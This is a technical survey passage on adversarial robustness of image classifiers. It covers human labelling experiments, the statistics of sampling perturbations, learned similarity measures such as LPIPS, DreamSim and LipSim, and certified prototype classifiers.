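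Even a labelling question can miss a change if the options are too narrow. If the only options are "cat" and "dog", a viewer who now sees a fox has to choose one of them, and may well choose the original label. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this objection to their own brief-viewing experiment. Harding and colleagues avoided the problem by letting participants type any answer. If a fixed list is necessary, it should include an option that rejects every class, such as "cannot tell" in Borji's protocol.

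An experiment testing whether a change preserves an image's label also needs the original image for comparison. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated about 20,000 digits near the boundaries between networks' categories and asked 246 participants, "What number is this image?" Participants gave noticeably varied answers to more than half of the digits. Because the generated digits had no originals, these answers measure ambiguity rather than label preservation.

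With suitable perturbations, a labelling question can reveal very large effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw photographs for 200 ms and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The perturbations had an ℓ2 size of up to 30, about the same as shifting every pixel value by 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network barely changed people's answers, but those computed on a network trained to resist perturbations led people to abandon the original category about 90% of the time at the largest size. When the perturbations were designed to suggest a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effect was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 ms.

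## From a sample of trials to a claim about every perturbation

A certificate covers every input in the permitted region, while an experiment covers only the inputs that viewers saw. For a CIFAR-10 image stored at 8 bits, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values take up to 17 levels. The number of pictures in the region can therefore have 3,780 digits. Researchers can show people only a tiny sample, and what they can infer about the rest depends on how they chose it.

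### 300 trials without a change

Suppose an experimenter draws 300 perturbations at random, applies each to a different photograph, shows each result to a different viewer, and finds that nobody's label changes. If the true rate of label changes were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^300. This is below 5% when p is above about 1%, so the experimenter can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons the general rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n.

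The 1% limit holds only for perturbations drawn the same way as those in the 300 trials. An adversary looks for the perturbation with the greatest effect, and the trials don't show how often that perturbation would succeed. Their result is consistent with every photograph having a perturbation that changes its label, as long as random draws rarely hit one.

Random trials can miss an image classifier's errors even when some lie very close to the original image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added random noise with a typical ℓ2 length of 31.4 to a photograph of a panda. An ImageNet classifier called 0.1% of the noisy pictures a miniature poodle. An experimenter who ran 300 random trials would have a 74% chance of never seeing that mistake. A targeted search found an error at a distance of 0.189 from the photograph,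 and an untargeted search found one at 0.024, more than a thousand times closer than the noisy pictures.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, whose boundary between two labels is flat. If random noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

d = −σ × z(μ),

where z is the function used earlier to calculate d′. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, d is 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 image, the same noise has a typical length of σ × √3,072, or about 5.5. Nearly all of that length goes in directions that make no difference to the answer. In the one direction that does, the noise typically moves the picture by only about 0.1. To show by random sampling that the nearest error was at least 5.5 away, an experimenter would have to establish an error rate below about 1 in 10⁶⁶⁹.

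Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most of the test images they examined came close to this formula. Nobody knows how flat people's boundaries are. One part of the argument applies to any fixed way of labelling pictures, however, including a panel's majority vote. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise changes a photograph's label at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within −σ × z(μ) of a picture with a changed label. Take noise of length 30 on a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. If it changed the panel's label once in 10²⁰ draws, half of the noisy pictures would still be within 0.72 of a changed label. No experiment could detect so low a rate. (The theorem concerns distances from the noisy pictures, not from the original photograph.)

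A search can also succeed by finding any of many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 images and, for each one, found up to 50 perpendicular directions in which a network's decision boundary was close. In random mixtures of those directions, the boundary was usually only a little farther away. An attack can therefore succeed in almost any direction within this 50-dimensional space. But on average, only 50/3,072, or 1.6%, of the squared length of a random whole-image perturbation lies in that space.

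### Repeated images and repeated viewers

The 1% limit also requires 300 independent trials, and few experiments with people have them. It is easier to show ten photographs to 30 viewers each, but a perturbation that makes a cat look like a dog to one viewer will probably do so to many others. In the extreme case, all viewers of a photograph give the same answer, and the 300 answers amount to ten independent results. The experimenter could then rule out only a rate of changed labels above 26% of photographs. If ten viewers judged 30 photographs each, there would be the same uncertainty about how other viewers would respond.

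Most experiments fall in between. If answers about the same photograph have a correlation of 0.2, then 300 answers from ten photographs carry about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 7%.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes the same problem in brain imaging. Most researchers would object to a study that compared five people with five others, but many accept comparisons between equally small sets of pictures. One remedy is to treat both the pictures and the people as samples when calculating uncertainty. Reznik and colleagues did this by repeating their analysis 10,000 times, each time with new random selections of participants and pictures from the study.

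### When a difference is not significant

Fazlija and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant difference as proof of no effect, and the warning applies well beyond image attacks. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those discussing a non-significant finding made this mistake.

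The remedy is again an equivalence test. A simple way to run one at the usual 5% level is to check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the chosen margin (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*).

Gaziv and colleagues tested how much random noise people tolerate in photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. The supplement to the published version of their paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, puts the threshold at an ℓ2 size of about 30. The median distance between two natural photographs is about 132. Up to the threshold, they describe human error rates as "nearly identical" to those on untouched pictures. The rates were 13.4% with noise and 11.6% without, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.6 percentage points.

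If the two estimates are independent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.7 to 8.3 points. The data are compatible with no effect but don't rule out a rise of five points or more. The interval would probably be narrower if the analysis compared the same viewers and photographs in both conditions.

Even a successful equivalence test would compare only averages. As with Papernot and colleagues' speckled digits, the average loss could be small even if a few pictures had lost their original label entirely.

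### Perturbations of the same size from different searches

Tests with random noise had suggested that people's labels are stable up to a distance of about 30. Gaziv and colleagues then tested whether a guided search within that distance could find perturbations that change what people see.

The researchers recruited 119 people online, all of whom had passed a screening task. Each session had 130 trials, 100 of them with pictures that might be perturbed. The task was the nine-way choice after 200 ms described in the previous section, with no mask and no time limit for the answer. Ten trials per session showed a plain circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these to measure how often a participant answered without paying attention (4.9% of the time on average) and corrected the results accordingly.

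To design the perturbations, they used four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained to resist perturbations with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, they searched for a perturbation that would stop the network from classifying it in its original category, and for others that would make the network classify it in a particular target category. They repeated this at 14 budgets from 0.1 to 50. For comparison, they also blended photographs with pictures from the target category, within the same budgets.

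| How the researchers chose the perturbation | Effect on people at an ℓ2 size of 30 |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.4% errors, compared with 11.6% on untouched pictures |
| By blending in a picture of the target category | Target chosen no more often than for untouched pictures |
| By a search on the normally trained network | Little disruption, and no shift towards the target |
| By a search on the network trained with a budget of 3 | About 90% of answers no longer the original category; target chosen 60% of the time |

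The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on people. A search on a normally trained network can exploit the non-robust features described earlier, which people hardly use. Training against perturbations makes a network less sensitive to those features, so the search has to change features that people also use.

People also needed perturbations only about twice as large as a network did to show the same amount of disruption. To make the comparison fair, Gaziv and colleagues used a second network, trained in the same way but from a different random start, that they had not used to find the perturbations.

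These results don't refute robustness claims at the usual budgets for ImageNet, because the strong effects occur at an ℓ2 budget of 30, ten times the 3 commonly used in training. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, which allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 6.1. But a certificate for ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 budget of 30 would require a model to keep labels that most viewers no longer chose. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, Bartoldson and colleagues found images even within a standard budget that no longer fitted their labels.

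### A result that a better search can overturn

Before this experiment, a researcher could have tested people with random noise, blended pictures and attacks on ordinary networks, and reported that human labels are stable up to a distance of 30. That conclusion would have been false even if every measurement was correct. When the perturbations were made using the best of the four networks, people began choosing the target category more than 10% of the time at a distance of 9.

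Another network might lower that figure again. Gaziv and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because their networks only approximate human vision. In their experiment, the network trained with a budget of 3 was a much better guide than the one trained with a budget of 1, and slightly better than the one trained with a budget of 10.

A model's robust accuracy has the same limitation, since it is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower. But researchers can compute which small change would most increase a model's error. With people they have to rely on a substitute, so measurements of human stability probably overstate it more. Reznik and colleagues add that individual viewers are difficult to target directly, so each person may have weaknesses that nobody has found. An average over many viewers would hide most of these.

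To extend results from a sample of perturbations to every perturbation, an experimenter has to assume a limit on how fast people's answers can change. If the share of viewers who give the original label never falls by more than one percentage point per unit of ℓ2 distance, a photograph that 98% of viewers label correctly will keep its majority label up to a distance of 48. But in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the share fell from roughly 88% to 10% over a distance of 30, an average of 2.6 points per unit. With that rate as the limit, the majority label is guaranteed only up to a distance of about 18. A better search might find an even faster fall, which would reduce the guaranteed distance further.

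### Fitting the search to one brain

One way to improve the search is to fit the network to the brain it is meant to influence. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues did this in six experiments with three macaques (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025). They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition, usually at about ten sites at a time. On the first day, they measured the responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a perturbation-resistant network to those responses and used it to design small changes to new photographs. The next day, they showed the monkey the new photographs with and without the changes.

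In one test, the researchers tried to raise activity at a single site without changing the others. At three example sites, the average response rose by 3.5 to 5.4 times the standard deviation of that site's responses to ordinary photographs. One site, which recorded 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs, averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. The researchers describe the changes to the photographs as nearly imperceptible to the naked eye. When they targeted patterns of activity across several sites, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the size of the side effects.

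The monkeys only had to keep looking at a dot, so the experiments don't show whether the animals saw a different object. The researchers suggest that many states of this brain area may correspond to the same percept. If so, a large change in activity could leave the label unchanged. The study therefore gives no new estimate of how stable labels are. But it makes a much stronger search plausible, because perturbations designed for one animal's neurons had large effects on those neurons. The measured effects were still smaller than the network predicted, so the search could be improved. The researchers list tests of behaviour as future work.

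### The size of a concept

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* traces the difference between people and networks to the size of their concepts. It defines a network's concept of a cat as the set of all images that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident enough. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples covered, mainly with the participation ratio:

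(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along only one direction, and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally along every direction.

| Images | Pixel values | Concept of a standard network | Photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
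| ImageNet | 150,528 | More than 130,000 | About 20 |

A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to every picture, which would explain why a small perturbation can move almost any image into almost any class. In a simplified model, where a concept is an ellipsoid with d dimensions among D pixel values, the squared distance from a random picture to the concept is at least about (D − d)/6, so it shrinks as d approaches D. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had concepts with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250 on CIFAR-10.

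The evidence about networks is solid, but the comparison with people is much weaker. The figures of 10 and 20 come from collections of photographs, not human trials, and people recognise many images that are not ordinary photographs. If the human concept of a dog had only 20 dimensions, nearly every random perturbation of a dog photograph would move the image outside that concept and change its label. But in Gaziv and colleagues' test with random noise, people named the animals about as well as before.

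Another result from the 2023 experiment suggests that human concepts are larger. Gaziv and colleagues started some searches from noise instead of a photograph, and after changes of at most 30, people chose the target category 70% of the time. In the simplified model, a 20-dimensional concept would be about 158 away from a random picture of that size. The 70% may be too high, because participants had to pick one of nine animals, and the researchers say these pictures were often unconvincing for some categories. A fairer comparison would use the same starting noise for people and networks, let people answer "none of these", and measure how much the noise has to change before each recognises a dog.

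## LPIPS and other learned measures of visual similarity

People can judge only a small sample of the pictures in a permitted region, but a distance formula can score any of them. If a formula gave small distances only to pairs of pictures that people label alike, it could replace human judges.

Pixel distances don't meet this standard. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. They also added random noise of the same size to the original, and the result still shows a goldfinch.

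The two changes have the same size because the ℓ2 formula adds up squared changes without regard to where they occur. A change of ℓ2 size 19 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour photograph shifts each colour value by about 12 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, which looks like grain, while a change of the same size concentrated in one place is enough to paint in a different object.

### From network features to a distance

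Learned measures compare the responses of a neural network to two pictures instead of comparing the pixels. A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a grid of positions. At each position the network computes a list of numbers, one per channel, and each channel responds to a different local pattern, such as an edge or a texture. Zhang and colleagues turn these numbers into the LPIPS distance in five steps:

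1. Run both pictures through the same network and record the channel values at several layers.
2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its own length, so that every list has length 1. Only the mix of patterns then counts, not the overall strength of the response.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, and multiply the difference in each channel by a weight fitted to human judgements.
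4. Square the results, add them up over the channels, and average over all positions in the layer.
5. Add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{i,j} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_{l,ij} − ŷ⁰_{l,ij}) ‖²

Here l runs over the layers, H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l's grid, and i and j give the position in that grid. The lists ŷ and ŷ⁰ are the normalised channel values for the two pictures, w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

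This toy calculation uses a network with two layers of two channels each. The first layer has two positions and channel weights of 1 and 0.5. The second has one position and channel weights of 1 and 1.

| | Original | Altered | Original, normalised | Altered, normalised | Weighted squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first position | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
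| Layer 1, second position | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 |
| Layer 2, only position | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 |

The first layer contributes 0.625, the average of 0 and 1.25, and the second contributes 0.08, so the distance is 0.705. The first position adds 0 because its response doubled in strength but kept the same mix of patterns.

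Zhang and colleagues left the network unchanged and adjusted only the weights until the distances predicted people's choices as well as possible. For VGG, one of the networks they used, this meant fitting 1,472 numbers. On the outputs of real image-processing programs, the fitted weights raised agreement with people by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. Retraining the whole network on the human judgements gave worse results on those outputs than leaving it unchanged. Most of what LPIPS captures therefore comes from features the network learned while being trained to label photographs.

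### What the viewers judged

Online participants made the 484,300 forced choices behind LPIPS, each time picking which of two distorted 64-by-64-pixel patches was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the flaws typical of pictures restored or coloured by neural networks. Participants took about three seconds per choice.

Participants often disagreed. If four out of five prefer one version, two participants chosen at random (with replacement) agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculated human consistency this way. They scored each measure by how often it matched an individual participant's choice, which would be 50% for random guessing.

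| | Average agreement with participants |
|---|---|
| Other people | 73.9% |
| AlexNet features, without fitted weights | 68.9% |
| SqueezeNet features, without fitted weights | 68.6% |
| VGG features, without fitted weights | 67.0% |
| ℓ2 distance | 63.2% |

The ℓ2 distance does better here than the pineapple example suggests. It scores 13 points above guessing, compared with 19 for AlexNet's features and 24 for human consistency. AlexNet's features are a real improvement on ℓ2, but they are still far from a substitute for asking people.

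Participants judged how similar patches looked and were not asked what the patches showed. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that participants would respond to low-level appearance rather than meaning. Many such patches contain only an edge or some texture, with no object to name. A distance fitted to these judgments may predict whether two pictures look alike, but the data include no test of whether people would give them the same label.

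Similarity is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues point out that a red circle is like a red square in color but like a blue circle in shape. They therefore checked their data with a second test, of just noticeable differences, in which each question had a correct answer. Participants saw an original and a distorted patch for one second each, 250 ms apart, and said whether the two were the same. The team collected 28,800 answers. Measures that predicted the forced choices well also tended to predict these answers well, with a correlation of 0.93 across measures.

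The second test was noisy too. Participants called only 70.4% of the control pairs "same", although 80% were identical, so they must have seen a difference in at least 12% of the identical pairs.

### LPIPS as a budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to define the permitted region. They write that the region would ideally contain every picture that people cannot distinguish from the original. Nobody can compute that set, so they replaced it with every picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

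They modify the original formula by taking the square root of the total and setting all the weights to 1 to avoid the need for human data. In the toy example, the first layer then contributes 1 and the second 0.08, so the distance is √1.08, or about 1.04. Human judgements are used only in a separate experiment that tests this distance, not in calculating it.

An attack under this budget has to increase the classifier's error without going too far in LPIPS distance. The stronger of the two attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), searches for the picture x̃ that maximises

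L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

L is high when the classifier f scores a wrong label above the right one, y. The second term penalizes only pictures outside the budget ε. If the search ends outside the budget, the attack multiplies λ by ten and searches again, up to a limit. If the picture is still outside after that, the attack pulls it back inside. Their other attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), takes small steps that increase the error and pulls the picture back within the budget after each one.

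To test whether the distance reflects what people notice, the team collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed a photograph and an attacked version of it, with the same timing as in Zhang and colleagues' second test. The photographs came from ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs "different". For attacked pairs, the rates depended on the attack and its budget:

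| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD, LPIPS distance of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, LPIPS distance of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |
| ℓ∞ attack, 2, 4 or 8 out of 255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Recolouring attack | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Laidlaw and colleagues found that an attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94). They took this as support for the measure and used a distance of 0.5 as the standard bound in their evaluations.

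The correlation is high partly because it compares averages. Seven attacks at three bounds give only 21 averages, which hide any disagreement about individual pictures. Even the averages don't correlate perfectly. At the same bound of 0.5, participants noticed 27% of LPA's changes but only 9% of PPGD's. Some of the gap may arise because LPA uses more of the allowed distance. Still, Laidlaw and colleagues call LPA's changes imperceptible, which is hard to accept given the 27% rate.

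How often people notice an attack also depends on the test. Participants in this study noticed 39% of ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, while those in Redgrave and Czajka's bird survey, who had seen examples beforehand, detected over 80% at that size. Neither experiment asked participants to label the images.

The LPIPS budget worked well for training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier against a fast version of their attack and tested it on five kinds of change unseen in training: ℓ∞, ℓ2, compression, spatial distortion and recolouring. On ImageNet-100, it resisted all five on 32.5% of the photographs, compared with 12.3% for training against ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for training against ℓ∞ attacks. This is probably because recolouring or bending a picture produces such a large pixel distance that an ℓ2 budget large enough to include these changes would also include severe noise. LPIPS distances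 for the different kinds of attack were much closer together.

An LPIPS budget means little unless the researcher names the network used to compute the distance. Distances computed with AlexNet tend to be about twice those computed with ResNet-50. In one variant of the training method, the network being trained also computes the distance, so the set of permitted images changes during training. A model could in principle satisfy such a budget partly by changing how it measures distance, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a separate AlexNet for their main evaluations.

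The team also used the same bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, although its human study covered only ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, images from four common attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13 from their originals, so a region with a radius of 0.5 would leave out many of the changes that standard benchmarks test.

### DreamSim and attacks on similarity measures

DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is built for similarity between whole pictures. It joins the outputs of three large networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, into a single list of numbers f(x). The distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

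d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − cos(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Fu and colleagues then adjusted the networks using NIGHT, a collection of human forced choices. Each item has a reference picture, two variations of it, and a record of which variation people found more similar to the reference. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) treated DreamSim as the leading measure of its time and tested whether an attacker could mislead it.

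The attack searches for a small perturbation that makes the DreamSim distance between a picture and its perturbed copy as large as possible. In the published examples, the two look the same to a person, but DreamSim puts them as far apart as the original and a picture of something else. Earlier work had found similar weaknesses in LPIPS, including sensitivity to shifts of a single pixel. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that someone could use such attacks to get past filters that detect copied images.

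This weakness can cause two problems for robustness claims. If a harmless change produces a large distance, the changed picture falls outside the permitted region, so the claim doesn't cover it. If the distance is too small, the region can include a picture with a different label. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues that makes the second problem plausible. The attack perturbs a picture so that, according to the measure, it becomes less similar to its original and more similar to a very different picture. If a perturbed photograph of a dog gets close enough to a photograph of a truck, the truck's permitted region contains a picture that people call a dog, and a model that is robust throughout the region has to call it a truck.

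Researchers have tried several defences. E-LPIPS averages the distance over random transformations of the pictures, and R-LPIPS trains the measure on attacked examples. Another approach adds filters that make LPIPS less sensitive to small shifts. These methods resist the attacks their designers tried, but there is no proof that a stronger attack will fail.

LipSim, the measure that Ghazanfari and colleagues propose, does come with a proof. It uses a network that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves farther than its input does in ℓ2 distance. The network also scales every output list to length 1, so the cosine of the angle between two lists is the sum of their products, channel by channel. If a perturbation δ changes the first picture, its list moves by at most ‖δ‖₂. Since the other list has length 1, the distance between the pictures changes by no more than that:

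|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The same reasoning gives a certificate for forced choices. Suppose the LipSim distance from a reference picture is 0.3 to one variation and 0.4 to the other, and the lists for the two variations are 0.5 apart. The certified radius is the difference between the first two distances divided by the third, or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A perturbation of the reference picture with an ℓ2 norm below 0.2 cannot change which variation is closer under LipSim.

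DreamSim's networks are not 1-Lipschitz, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a new network to reproduce DreamSim's outputs on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on the human choices in NIGHT. The certificate applies to the new network and guarantees only that the measure is stable, not that it was right about the reference picture or that people's answers would stay the same.

The guarantee also ties LipSim's distance to pixel distance. For lists with a Euclidean length of 1, the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so LipSim's distance between a picture and its perturbed copy is at most ‖δ‖₂²/2. A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.5 gets a distance of at most 0.125, however different the two pictures look to people. This limit protects LipSim against changes that matter only to a network, but it would also make LipSim understate any change of that size that mattered to people.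 For large changes, the guarantee has no effect, because a cosine distance cannot exceed 2. For the pineapple, the formula gives a limit of 19 on how much the distance can change.

### Certified classification under LPIPS

A certificate for a classifier can also use an LPIPS budget directly, and Voráček and Hein (2022) present what they believe to be the first of this kind in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*. Their classifier stores a set of labelled prototypes, reference points adjusted during training, and gives each picture the label of the nearest one. On CIFAR-10, a prototype classifier that uses pixel distance is not accurate enough to be competitive, so they use LPIPS instead.

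The proof needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose a picture of a cat is 0.3 from the nearest cat prototype and 0.9 from the nearest prototype of any other class. A perturbation of size r can increase the first distance to at most 0.3 + r and reduce the second to no less than 0.9 − r. The cat prototype therefore stays nearest as long as r is below 0.3. In general,

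certified radius = (distance to nearest wrong prototype − distance to nearest correct prototype) / 2

This proof works for the version Voráček and Hein use, which takes a square root, but not for Zhang and colleagues' original formula, which adds up squares without taking a root. Squared distances can break the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared lengths of the two short steps add up to 2, but the squared length of the whole trip is 4.

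*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports 80.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 40.5% certified accuracy. The comparison model, a ResNet-50 trained by Laidlaw and colleagues, scored 71.6% on unaltered images and 9.8% under their strongest attack. The true gap in robust accuracy may be larger than the gap between these figures, because the 40.5% is a lower bound and the 9.8% is an upper bound. The comparison is fair only if both figures use the same LPIPS network, weights and bound, since all three affect the size of the region of allowed image changes.

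The certificate applies to human perception only as far as LPIPS matches human judgment. The prototype classifier chooses labels using the same distance that defines the certified region, which gives it an advantage on this test. If LPIPS puts a picture of a dog very close to a picture of a truck, the classifier and the certificate share the same error. If a harmless change produces a large LPIPS distance, the changed picture lies outside the certified region and the proof does not cover it. Voráček and Hein acknowledge that judging whether two pictures have the same content would require a human oracle, and they present distance measures as a proxy for one.

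### Why a perfect distance is as hard as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues ask what a distance would need in order to replace the oracle completely. They call a distance aligned with the oracle O if, for every picture x and all pictures x₁ and x₂,

O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x) together imply dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Every picture of a cat must be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of something else, even if one shows a black cat asleep in a basket and the other a white cat seen from behind. The goldfinch example is enough to show that the ℓ2 distance fails this requirement, because the noisy goldfinch is as far from the original as the pineapple is.

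If a distance is not aligned, there is at least one image x for which some image x₁ with the same label is farther away than the nearest image x₂ with a different label. A budget too small to reach x₂ also leaves out x₁, so the model may change its answer at x₁ and make a sensitivity error. A budget large enough to include x₂ forces a robust model to give x₂ the same answer as x, which is an invariance error. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that robustness within a budget cannot prevent both kinds of error with such a distance.

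A better distance would solve the problem, but their Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof has two directions:

- **From distance to classifier.** Take one labelled picture from each class. To classify a new picture, measure its distance to each of them and copy the label of the nearest. If the new picture shows a cat, alignment guarantees that the stored cat is closer than any other stored picture, so the answer is always correct. For CIFAR-10, ten labelled pictures would be enough.
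- **From classifier to distance.** Take a classifier that is always correct. Define the distance between two pictures as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

The first direction is the one that matters for robustness claims. Anyone who had an aligned distance could already classify every picture correctly, and would not need to certify a separate, less accurate model. The second direction shows that an aligned distance has little to do with visual similarity, since it can treat all cats as identical.

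The proof also gives a simple way to test existing measures. If LPIPS were aligned with human labels on CIFAR-10, a classifier could reach perfect accuracy with ten ordinary photographs as prototypes, one per class. Voráček and Hein's LPIPS classifier mislabels about one unaltered picture in five, even with prototypes trained for the task, so LPIPS is evidently far from aligned.

### Whether an approximate distance is enough

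Robustness claims arguably don't need a perfect distance. Lemma 4 concerns distances that work for every pair of pictures, while a certificate needs only a region around each test image where people's labels stay the same. A conservative perturbation budget can provide that region even if the distance doesn't rank all pictures correctly by similarity. For example, the ℓ∞ distance is badly misaligned with human perception, but a budget of 0.007, as in the perturbed panda, preserves people's labels for almost any clear photograph.

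This reply is correct as far as the lemma goes, but a budget small enough to be safe leaves out many changes that people would ignore. With a better measure, a safe budget leaves out fewer of them, and Laidlaw and colleagues' training results suggest that LPIPS reduces the number considerably.

An approximate distance may well be enough for training. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses LPIPS to train with budgets so large that some attacks change the oracle's label. As Gaziv and colleagues found with human viewers, attacks on a robust network tend to alter features that people use, so training the network to keep its answer on the altered pictures would teach it the wrong label. The remedy is to add an LPIPS penalty to the attack. As the penalty grows, the attack shifts from changes that affect the oracle's label to changes that don't. If the penalty is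 wrong for a few pictures, the network learns from a few bad examples, which need not do much harm.

A certificate tolerates less error in the distance measure because it covers every picture in the region, so an approximate distance is good enough only if its error has a known limit. Suppose there were a true perceptual distance, that people's labels could change only at a true distance of 1 or more, and that the measured distance was never wrong by more than a factor of 2 in either direction. The measured budget would have to be below 0.5, since a measured 0.5 might be a true 1. But a change with a true distance just above 0.25 might measure more than 0.5 and fall outside the region, so the certificate would be sure to cover only changes up to a quarter of the safe distance. In general, an error factor of k reduces the distance guaranteed to be covered by a factor of k².

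Nobody has established such a limit for LPIPS or DreamSim. The correlation of 0.94 describes averages over attacks, not the worst picture in a region. The attacks on DreamSim suggest a very large error factor, because they make it assign a distance typical of unrelated pictures to two that look the same. LipSim limits how fast its distance can change relative to pixel distance, but not relative to human perception.

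Even a perfect measure of how different two pictures look could not guarantee that similar pictures have the same label, because two almost identical drawings of a duck-rabbit near the category boundary can have different majority labels. A single budget for all pictures would have to be small enough for these drawings. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the threshold at which people notice a change may depend on the picture, and the distance to the nearest change of label certainly does. It would be more workable to base each picture's budget on how strongly people agree about its label, and then show viewers the pictures that an attack on the measure identifies as most doubtful.

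### Whether human-like models are more robust

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether models that resemble people more closely also resist attacks better, as they should if robust vision depends on seeing as people do. They studied 118 image classifiers and later expanded the study to 144. They took scores from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare models with biological vision. Some tests compare a model's internal activity with brain recordings, others compare its answers and mistakes with people's, and a third group, called engineering tests, measures accuracy on distorted or unusual pictures. The researchers then attacked each model at three small ℓ∞ budgets.

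In the expanded study, Hoak and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average score could account for:

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain activity | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Similarity to human behaviour is the score closest to what a robustness claim needs, but it predicts almost nothing about adversarial robustness beyond the smallest attack budget. At the largest budget tested, which is only a quarter of the RobustBench budget for ImageNet, none of the three relationships is statistically significant. The decline may partly be a floor effect, since stronger attacks may bring many models close to zero accuracy and leave few differences to predict.

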